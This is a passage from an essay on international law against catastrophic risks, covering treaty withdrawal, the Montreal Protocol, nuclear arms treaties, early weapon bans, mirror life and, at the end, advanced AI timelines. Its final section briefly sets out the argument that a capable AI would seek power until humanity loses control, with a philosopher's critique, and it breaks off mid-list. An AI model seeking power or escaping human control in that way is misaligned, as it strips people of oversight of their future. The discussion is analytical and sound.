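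She concedes serious objections. A new crime might make international criminal law more fragile, and it might lead powerful people to hide what they are doing, which could increase the danger. She leaves open how to connect an individual with a group's conduct, which excuses to allow and how to punish the guilty. International criminal law also has no crime of mere endangerment, although national systems have many.

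On McKinnon's account, a reckless person is aware of the danger and ignores it. An official who never orders a safety assessment might therefore escape conviction, and the crime could even discourage officials from ordering one. The state would still be in breach of its duty of prevention, because that duty depends on what the state ought to have known.

The threshold is also demanding. McKinnon borrows it from the philosopher Henry Shue: the possible loss must be massive, prevention must not cost too much, and the danger must be significantly likely, with its mechanism well understood and the conditions for it already building up. Nuclear winter and extreme warming might qualify. McKinnon puts AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology among the dangers with much less evidence or reliable theory behind them, so the crime would be hardest to prove for the newest technologies.

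Enforcement would again depend largely on consent. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the International Criminal Court, the obvious place to try such cases. A prosecution would be most realistic against someone who had lost power or travelled to a country willing to arrest them. The threat of prosecution might still deter an executive or a scientist more than a claim for damages in 2080 would, since they could go to prison within their lifetime.

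## Treaties that must outlast the governments that sign them

A prosecutor or an injured state can rely only on a rule that was in force when the harmful act occurred. If a treaty forbids a dangerous technology until 2060, a government may build it in 2061 unless customary law also forbids it. A treaty against a distant danger therefore has to remain in force through many elections, coups and changes of policy.

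### The commitment problem

The government that signs such a treaty bears much of the burden, while most of the benefit comes under later governments, any of which may withdraw. This is a commitment problem, because a government cannot guarantee what a later one will want to do. It also weakens the case for signing, since a government that expects the treaty to collapse would be accepting burdens for protection that never arrives.

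Suppose a treaty can avert a danger only if two countries both stay in it for forty years, and each country will have ten governments in that time. If each government has a 90% chance of staying in the treaty, the chance that one country stays throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that both do is about 12%. If each government's chance of staying rises to 99%, the chance that both countries stay throughout is about 82%.

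The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time because a new president had reversed his predecessor's policy.

Governments are more tempted to leave a treaty that demands a continuing sacrifice than one whose main burden comes at the start. Once a country has paid to convert its factories, for instance, later governments save little by leaving. But if the treaty bans a weapon that the country's generals want, every new government will be tempted to leave.

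### The law on leaving a treaty

The general rules on leaving a treaty are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and courts apply many of them as custom to states outside the convention. A state may leave as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, the convention presumes that no party may leave. A state can overcome that presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, but it must give twelve months' notice.

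In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the treaty. States could therefore make a treaty on dangerous technology much harder to leave by omitting the exit clause. They rarely do so in arms control, because governments are reluctant to give up the option of leaving.

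The official British text (FCDO, 1980), from the UK's foreign ministry, lists other grounds for ending a treaty, including breach, impossibility and a fundamental change of circumstances. A change of circumstances can justify ending a treaty only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Because this test is strict, a treaty meant to last a century can't be ended merely because almost everything will change in that time.

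Hungary argued that changed circumstances entitled it to end its treaty on the Danube dams, citing the fall of communism, the project's declining profitability and new environmental knowledge. The ICJ rejected this argument in 1997, reasoning that such a plea must succeed only in exceptional cases if treaties are to remain stable. It also noted that the treaty itself gave the parties ways to take new knowledge into account.

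Breach is a more serious weakness for arms control, because one state's violation can lawfully release the states that complied. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, any other party may suspend its own obligations if one state's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament is the usual example, because a state that disarms while its rival secretly rearms is in danger.

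A state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for violations it committed before the withdrawal took effect, as Helfer notes in *Exiting Custom*. It also remains bound by customary law, so a government that left a treaty on dangerous pathogens would still owe its neighbours due diligence.

National law can make leaving a treaty harder. Helfer observes in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* that the executive usually decides on withdrawal alone. In 2016, South Africa's government gave notice, without parliament's approval, that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled in 2017 that the government needed that approval first, and the government revoked the notice. Requiring parliament's approval gives a treaty some protection against a single leader, but less against a leader whose party controls parliament.

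### How often states leave

Helfer (2005) produced the best-known count of treaty withdrawals. Couveinhes Matsumoto (2022), in *La dénonciation des traités*, gives its total as 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year. He warns that a purely formal count makes today's withdrawals look like a long-standing routine, when they may reflect a deliberate new policy.

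A separate count of only unilateral exits from 1945 to 2010 found 572, against 74,255 ratifications, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. Only 222 of those exits were the first from their treaty. This may be because one departure encourages others, but the same pattern would appear if states were leaving treaties that had become useless.

These totals are a poor guide to treaties meant to prevent catastrophe. Many treaties require little of their parties, so the parties have little reason to withdraw. When a treaty limits a dangerous weapon, the withdrawal of one state that can build it may matter more than a hundred withdrawals from postal agreements.

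Helfer's 2005 article *Exiting Treaties* argues that exit can be beneficial, and treats exit clauses as a way to help states reach agreement while deterring opportunism afterwards. Governments unsure of the future may accept stricter obligations if they know they can leave. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) compares this argument with the idea, associated with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that getting out of a contract can be good for an economy. The comparison works for trade, where a departing state's partners lose business and can look for new partners, but it is less reassuring when a single departure can start an arms race.

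### How the Montreal Protocol tightened itself

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions regenerate it.

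Governments acted before the evidence was complete. In March 1985 they adopted a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs, and two months later British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs caused this "ozone hole".

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required only that developed countries halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century, but it also contained an unusual procedure for going further. The parties may adjust the timetable for any substance the treaty already covers. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, including any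 that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

The parties used this procedure in 1990 to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. An ordinary amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. The parties still need an amendment to add a new substance.

Trade rules discouraged states from staying outside the treaty. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties and later stop selling to them, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and customers. Developing countries also received an extra ten years to comply and financial help. As WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains, the Multilateral Fund helps them meet their obligations through projects run by UN agencies, the World Bank or individual donor countries. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027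 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier funding, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The Montreal Protocol has lasted even though it allows parties to withdraw. A party that has been subject to the CFC limits for four years may leave on one year's notice, but none has done so, and every country has joined.

### When the ozone layer will recover

The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The gases already in the air take decades to disappear, so recovery is much slower than the phase-out. In its summary of the 2022 scientific assessment, the US atmospheric agency NOAA says ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific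 Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

News reports from 2026 give different dates for the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), citing a report by NASA and NOAA, gives the 2070s, while Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026), citing data the European Space Agency released in November, gives the 2060s. The size of the hole in a single year does not settle which date is right. An unusually strong polar vortex enlarged the 2026 hole, while the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025).

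A loophole in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material, or feedstock, for other products, on the assumption that little escapes. Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of production leaks, compared with 0.5% in their reference case. If this continues, they expect it to delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven). MIT gives the recovery date as 2073 instead of 2066. The parties probably cannot close the loophole by adjustment, because the exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production.

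### Whether ozone was an easy case

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that law can organize effort over several generations. A sceptic can answer that it required little of states, because substitutes were cheap and the benefits would come soon.

Much of the history supports the sceptic. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the replacements. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the American cost at roughly $20 billion and the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. On those figures, self-interest alone would have been enough for the American government to act.

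But the agency counted benefits as far ahead as 2165, so many of the people in its estimate had not been born. Substitutes also weren't ready for every use in 1987. Companies had known of possible replacements for years but had little reason to build factories for them until the treaty guaranteed a market, so the low cost was partly a result of the treaty itself.

The Montreal Protocol has also lasted partly because its main costs came early. Once a company has redesigned its refrigerators, a new government gains almost nothing by bringing CFCs back. The protocol therefore shows that a treaty can keep a long effort going after its parties have paid for the main change. It is weak evidence that governments will make large sacrifices for distant strangers, or that they will keep making them every year.

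### Nuclear treaties

Nuclear arms control requires repeated sacrifice. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and all promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but the treaty gives them no power to reject those reasons.

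North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave after all and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A notice period is useful only if it is long enough for other states to respond, and a country that has built up nuclear materials and expertise as a member may need little time to finish a weapon after it leaves.

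The NPT required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote, and under the treaty's terms this bound every party without new ratifications. The extension removed the end date but left the exit clause in place. States without nuclear weapons also lost some leverage, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers failed to disarm.

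The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review progress. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time running, after 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that a single regional issue had also blocked the two earlier conferences. According to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*, negotiators had already removed mentions of North Korea's nuclear programme from the draft. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

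The NPT has 191 member states, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). It stays in force when a review fails, but the parties lose a chance to strengthen it, and the next review cycle doesn't end until 2031.

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have been less durable. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed three months after the Montreal Protocol, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in August 2019 after giving six months' notice. American officials also complained that China, which was outside the treaty, was free to build such missiles.

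New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its compliance in 2023, and the United States took countermeasures (Sethi, 2025, *No second to spare*). The treaty expired in February 2026, and by May nothing had replaced it. An early draft at the NPT conference called on the two countries to begin negotiating a successor, but the last draft omitted that call.

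| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year | No party has left |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No end date | Six months | Ended in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Three months | Expired in 2026 |

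The Montreal Protocol and the INF Treaty had similar terms on duration, but only the Montreal Protocol survived. The two differed in how much a state could hope to gain by breaking the rules. A state that hides a stock of CFCs makes a little money, but one that hides a missile may gain power over a rival that has kept its promise. An arms treaty therefore depends on each side continuing to prefer mutual restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a view that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from acquiring the bomb. A treaty that depends on such conditions may weaken when they change.

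### The cost of an interruption

A gap in the ozone rules would do gradual damage that later governments could partly repair. With a risk that accumulates each year, such as nuclear war, a catastrophe could happen during the gap. If a treaty cuts the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a war over a century is about 9.5%. If the treaty lapses for ten of those years, the chance rises to about 17%.

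The effect of New START's expiry is unknown. The United States and Russia may keep their arsenals near the old limits because larger ones are expensive, or they may build up in response to each other and to China. Sethi argued before the expiry that the limits should stay in place even if the treaty lapsed. The two countries can observe the limits voluntarily, but without inspections each has to trust the other's account or rely on its own intelligence.

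Treaties that require states to destroy weapons have more lasting effects than treaties that only limit their number. The end of the INF Treaty did not bring back the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had scrapped. A state that has dismantled a weapon needs time and money to replace it, and rivals may notice the work. According to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited by The Straits Times, the world had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, including those awaiting dismantling. It had roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Treaties account for only part of this decline, since the Cold War also ended.

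### Binding successors to a mistake

A durable treaty also restricts people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson made the general objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law should expire after that time. Madison replied that some burdens, such as debts for lasting improvements, also benefit descendants, and that regular expiry would leave people unsure of their rights.

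Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next. Under that rule, the Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, would have expired in 2006, about sixty years before the ozone hole is expected to close. A new generation could have renewed it, but every renewal would have given a reluctant government another chance to demand concessions.

The objection is strongest when the original agreement was bad. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects existing foreign investments in energy, including oil and gas, for twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left in 2016, but in 2022 arbitrators ordered it to pay a British oil company about €190 million after it refused to permit an offshore project. Another panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one arbitrator, but the annulment did not affect the twenty-year clause.

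The same device could protect safety rules. A treaty on dangerous pathogens could require a state that withdraws to keep admitting inspectors for twenty years, though such a requirement would protect bad rules just as firmly.

Defenders of durable treaties reply that review clauses and adjustable annexes let later governments correct mistakes. The Montreal Protocol is a good example. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. But the correction was slow because HFCs were new to the treaty and each state had to ratify the amendment.

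A review clause is much less useful if one government can block every decision, as the NPT conferences show. The Montreal voting rule avoids that problem, though a state has to accept in advance that others may outvote it. Governments agreed to this for refrigerants, but a nuclear power would be far less likely to let two-thirds of the world set the size of its arsenal.

Joint revision still answers Jefferson's objection to binding later generations better than an easy exit does. It lets later governments change any rule they come to regard as a mistake, though they have to persuade one another first. That may take years, even when the government seeking the change is right. But if the treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, a government that was wrong could leave just as quickly.

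## Rules for technologies that do not yet exist

Joint revision helps governments correct a treaty once they know how a technology behaves, but it helps less with writing a rule before anyone has built the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

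Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe substitute for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. A ban would have cost almost nothing then, but nobody had a reason to propose one. By the time Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, industries in many countries relied on these gases.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they could easily reverse, so that they could correct their mistakes as they found them. He thought better forecasts would not solve the problem. His advice is sensible for most technologies, but it fails if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe, in which case governments have to act on theory or not at all.

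Theory alone is sometimes enough to predict the dangers of a technology that does not yet exist. In 1940, five years before the first nuclear test, two physicists in Birmingham calculated that a few kilograms of uranium could destroy the centre of a city.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In the late 1950s, American officers and engineers began designing satellites that would carry nuclear warheads and release them on command. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, explains that the idea was attractive because the warheads could reach their targets within minutes and the satellites would be hard for an enemy to find or destroy.

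A July 1963 assessment by American intelligence agencies, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), found that the Soviet Union could put one or a few armed satellites into orbit at any time, for about $50 million each, but that its existing missiles could deliver similar warheads more accurately and reliably. A force of five to ten satellites would cost about $1 billion to set up and another $500 million to $1 billion a year to maintain, when the Soviet Union was spending little more than $6 billion a year on all its long-range forces.

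Three months later, on 17 October 1963, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution against stationing weapons of mass destruction in space, by acclamation according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Outer Space Treaty made the commitment binding in 1967. Article IV forbids states from placing such weapons in orbit, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

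Governments had therefore foreseen the weapon correctly, and they gave up something their own experts thought inferior to what they already had. They also had some experience from July 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation endangered satellites and worried the planners of crewed flights.

Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, doubted that a ban on armed satellites was wise. He thought they might make a surprise attack less tempting, because the attacker could not be sure of destroying them, and he accused their critics of "intellectual laziness". His objection applies to any early ban, since a weapon that looks frightening might make war less likely.

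The treaty was tested almost immediately. In November 1967, a month after it entered into force, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would carry its warhead part of the way around the Earth and then drop out of orbit. It could approach the United States from the south, where there was little radar. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* sets out McNamara's reasons for finding no violation:

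- The tests had not carried a nuclear warhead.
- The vehicle had come down before completing an orbit.
- The treaty did not prohibit developing such a weapon.

American diplomats had argued privately that the treaty was not limited to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. The administration later said that even a test with a live warhead would have been lawful, because the treaty was aimed at weapons kept in space more permanently. The Space Review attributes this generous reading mainly to politics, since Washington needed Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union gave up the system within twenty years and never put a warhead in orbit.

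The Outer Space Treaty did take one option away from the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep open the possibility of nuclear-armed satellites that would shoot down missiles, but the State Department concluded that Article IV prohibited them.

In 1966 the Joint Chiefs warned that the United States could not verify whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. Civilian officials answered that one hidden bomb would not upset the balance of power, and that nobody could hide enough bombs to do so. That was reasonable when the United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, but it would be a poor answer for a pathogen that can reproduce, because a single hidden sample might be enough.

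States may now have to give up more to comply with the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing an orbital nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some engineers were working on lasers that would permanently blind enemy soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a ban in 1986, with support from the International Committee of the Red Cross, but many governments thought the weapons were science fiction.

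Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* describes what campaigners against blinding lasers feared. The ICRC said that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts expected the weapons to reach terrorists and repressive governments. At an ICRC meeting in 1991, participants added an argument aimed at rich countries, that their monopoly on the weapons would last 20 or 30 years at most.

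Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two blinding laser weapons for sale, which made the danger harder to dismiss. The United States cancelled its own research programme that year. In October, states adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. By July 2024, 110 states had ratified it, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

States gave up very little by agreeing to ban blinding laser weapons. The protocol does not prohibit lasers that guide weapons, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily, or blinding that is an incidental effect of a lawful use of lasers. Armies can also use guns and other conventional weapons to stop enemy soldiers.

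Human Rights Watch claims that nobody has ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, and suggests that the stigma of the ban may have helped prevent this. The organization was campaigning for a similar ban on autonomous weapons when it made this claim, and "never produced" is hard to reconcile with the 1995 advertisements for them. But there is no sign that any army has adopted the weapons, even in states outside the protocol.

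### When a banned weapon becomes useful

Both bans prohibited weapons that few generals wanted, so their success is weak evidence that governments would give up something valuable. An earlier ban gives a better idea of what happens when a weapon improves. In 1899, states agreed not to drop bombs from balloons for five years. Such bombing was then too inaccurate to have much military use. France, Germany and Italy, which were making progress with aircraft, opposed renewing the ban in 1907. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by 1918 all the major powers at war had bombed enemy cities.

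| Ban | What states feared | What they gave up | Whether compliance became costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons (1899) | Inaccurate bombs | Very little at the time | Yes, and the major powers let it lapse |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | Warheads minutes from any target | A weapon inferior to existing missiles | Slightly in 1967, perhaps more now |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Cheap weapons that blind soldiers and civilians | One use of a common technology | Apparently not |

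Defenders of early rules reply that even a failed ban can be useful later. In 1868, European states renounced small explosive bullets. Britain later developed a bullet that expanded inside the body instead of exploding. In 1899, other governments pointed out that it caused the same kind of suffering, and they banned it too. Diplomats also built on the early rules on bombing when they agreed in 1977 to protect civilians from air attack.

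The 1977 rules on air raids came more than sixty years after the first raids. A similar delay would be far too long for a technology whose first use could kill most of humanity.

### Drafting by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines its ban mainly by purpose, because genetic engineering was only just beginning and no list could have covered every organism that scientists might one day make. Article I forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans equipment designed to use them in war.

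Under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government that stores tonnes of it will struggle to name a peaceful use. The same requirement of a peaceful purpose applies to an organism that nobody had imagined in 1972. The parties have confirmed at their review conferences that Article I covers synthetic agents.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents according to their purpose, so it can cover agents that did not exist when it was written. This solves the drafting problem in the 1925 ban on gas weapons, whose reference to "analogous" materials did not extend to nuclear weapons. But purpose is harder to verify than the number of missiles a state holds, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.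 Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. No one has created a mirror organism.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural organisms. They feared that escaped mirror bacteria could spread among people, animals and plants, because immune systems might fail to recognize them and natural predators might not control them. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. The group thought the technology was probably at least ten years away, and asked funders not to support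 it unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not object to individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

Scientists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September. Participants debated how much of the earlier research should also stop. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but neither the recommendation nor the meetings bind any government.

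The Biological Weapons Convention would almost certainly apply to a mirror bacterium despite its unusual chemistry, because the convention covers biological agents whatever their "origin or method of production". A state that made one as a weapon would be in breach. A university that made one to study how life began would have a peaceful purpose, though, and the convention does not regulate accidents. A lawyer could argue that no quantity of such an organism is ever justified, because even one living cell could start an outbreak. A government that trusted its laboratory would disagree, and the convention has no court or inspectorate to settle the dispute.

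Other rules fill only part of this gap. The duty of prevention would require a government to assess the experiment before allowing it, but would leave the decision to that government. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 regulates modified organisms mainly when they cross borders, and the United States has not joined it.

A new treaty could close the gap by banning the creation of any mirror organism that can reproduce, whatever the purpose. Purpose is a good test when the danger is deliberate misuse, but when the organism itself is dangerous, a ban is safer because even a well-meaning scientist can cause an accident.

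Mirror life is also an unusually easy case for an early ban. No industry depends on it, and much of the expected medical benefit could come from molecules that cannot reproduce. The scientists might be wrong about the danger, but testing it with a living mirror bacterium would require making one. If they are wrong, a ban would sacrifice some knowledge and perhaps a few ways of producing medicines. The greater difficulty is enforcing a ban over several decades, as the work becomes cheaper and more laboratories can do it.

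### Tools for acting early

Proactive law began in Scandinavia in the late 1990s as an approach to national law and contracts, according to Saliternik and Shlomo Agon, who want to extend it to treaties. Its supporters wanted lawyers to prevent problems and look for opportunities before a dispute arose. The comparison between contracts and treaties has limits, because two companies drafting a contract usually both want the project to succeed, while states negotiating over a weapon may each hope to gain an advantage.

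Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new dangers. *The Province of All Mankind* describes two forecasts from the space race that provide evidence for and against it. In 1962 the CIA thought that a Soviet orbital weapon could reach the development stage as early as 1965, which is when the Soviet Union began testing one. But a few years earlier Roy Johnson, the head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had told Congress that twenty years of work might produce a death ray and that the nuclear bomb would by then be out of date. The CIA's forecast was much easier to make than a prediction of a new invention, because it looked only three years ahead at a country that was already building rockets.

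Scientific panels assess the evidence once a danger has been identified. They have helped governments agree on the facts about ozone and the climate, but governments that agree on the facts do not always act on them. The climate panel published its first report in 1990, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The Biological Weapons Convention has lacked such a panel. Its parties have discussed creating one for years, and in December 2024 they again failed to agree. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI.

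A framework treaty sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols. This saves time when governments want a rule, but it also lets them discuss an issue without adopting a rule when they do not want one. The ban on blinding lasers was possible partly because states could add it to a framework convention on conventional weapons adopted in 1980. Members of the same convention took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and had agreed on no binding rule a decade later.

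A trigger brings a duty into force when a particular event happens or a measurement reaches a threshold. This could ease the Collingridge dilemma, because governments would accept the duty while it placed no burden on them and would have to act only if the danger grew. Under the International Health Regulations, for instance, a single human case of a new type of influenza obliges a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours.

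The evidence for triggers is mixed. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but an independent review later called February a lost month because many countries waited to see what would happen. A trigger is therefore much more useful if the treaty also specifies what governments must do when it is met. Governments may also try to evade thresholds. According to another essay in The Space Review, the Soviet Union defended its orbital missile by insisting that it would not complete an orbit. A trigger for mirror life would have to come well before anyone had made a living mirror cell, perhaps when a laboratory first applied for funding to make one.

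Scheduled review lets governments update a rule as they learn more. For a catastrophic technology, it is safer for the rule to stay in force if they cannot agree. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both stay in force when a review conference fails, whereas the balloon ban of 1899 expired automatically, just as the weapon was becoming useful.

Some legal duties could start with the engineers who design a technology. In *International Law by Design*, Djeffal describes workshops that try to bring legal principles into the design of technology. Participants assess an existing AI application and then invent new ones. Several groups thought of a tool that would simplify official language to help people with disabilities. This is evidence that the method produces useful ideas, but it has not been tried on a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

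### The cost of false alarms

Extremely dangerous technologies are probably rare, so even a competent panel would raise many false alarms. Suppose it examines 1,000 new technologies, and ten of them could cause a catastrophe. It recognizes nine of the ten, but also raises the alarm over 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50. Only nine of its 59 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

If governments banned a technology after every alarm, they would lose about 50 harmless technologies, some of which might have saved lives. Investigating each alarm first, at $5 million each, would cost about $300 million in total, which is small compared with the damage from one pandemic. The investigations would have to be quick, though, and after 50 false alarms governments might ignore the next one.

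In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the experiments proved safer than expected. Patients were using insulin from genetically engineered bacteria by 1982, so the pause did not delay medicine for long. But one national agency controlled the guidelines, which made them much easier to relax than a treaty requiring every party's consent would have been.

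A premature rule can also obstruct protection against another catastrophe. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid only a few years before it was due to hit the Earth, a nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids its parties to set off such an explosion in space, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to keep a nuclear device in orbit, with no exception in either treaty for asteroids. Governments would probably set the rules aside in an emergency, but parties to the test ban cannot lawfully test the method beforehand. An exception for planetary defence would solve that problem, but it would also give governments an excuse to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

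## Advanced AI as a test

Governments still have time to write rules for mirror life before anyone makes it. They may have much less time for advanced AI, because companies already sell capable systems and are trying to build far stronger ones. Critics of international law usually worry that governments neglect people who will live centuries from now, but advanced AI may also endanger people alive today, including the officials who negotiate the rules.

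### How soon the danger could come

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century.

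Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. The institute asked about a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over AI research well before that. Clark's company also benefits if investors believe in rapid progress. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

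If the slow forecast is right, governments have about 24 years, slightly longer than the time between the first warning about CFCs and the deadline for developed countries to stop using them. If the fast forecast is right, a treaty negotiated at the usual speed would come after the event. Slow procedures would then be a greater problem than short-term thinking, since even a leader who looks only five years ahead would have a reason to act. Discounting would hardly matter either, because at a 3% rate a loss five years away keeps 86% of its value.

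A near-term danger could still have permanent effects. If humanity lost control of its future in 2030, every later generation would bear the loss.

### Doubts about the danger

One common argument for alarm is that a capable AI with almost any goal would seek power, because power is useful for most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this argument runs together three claims:

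- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

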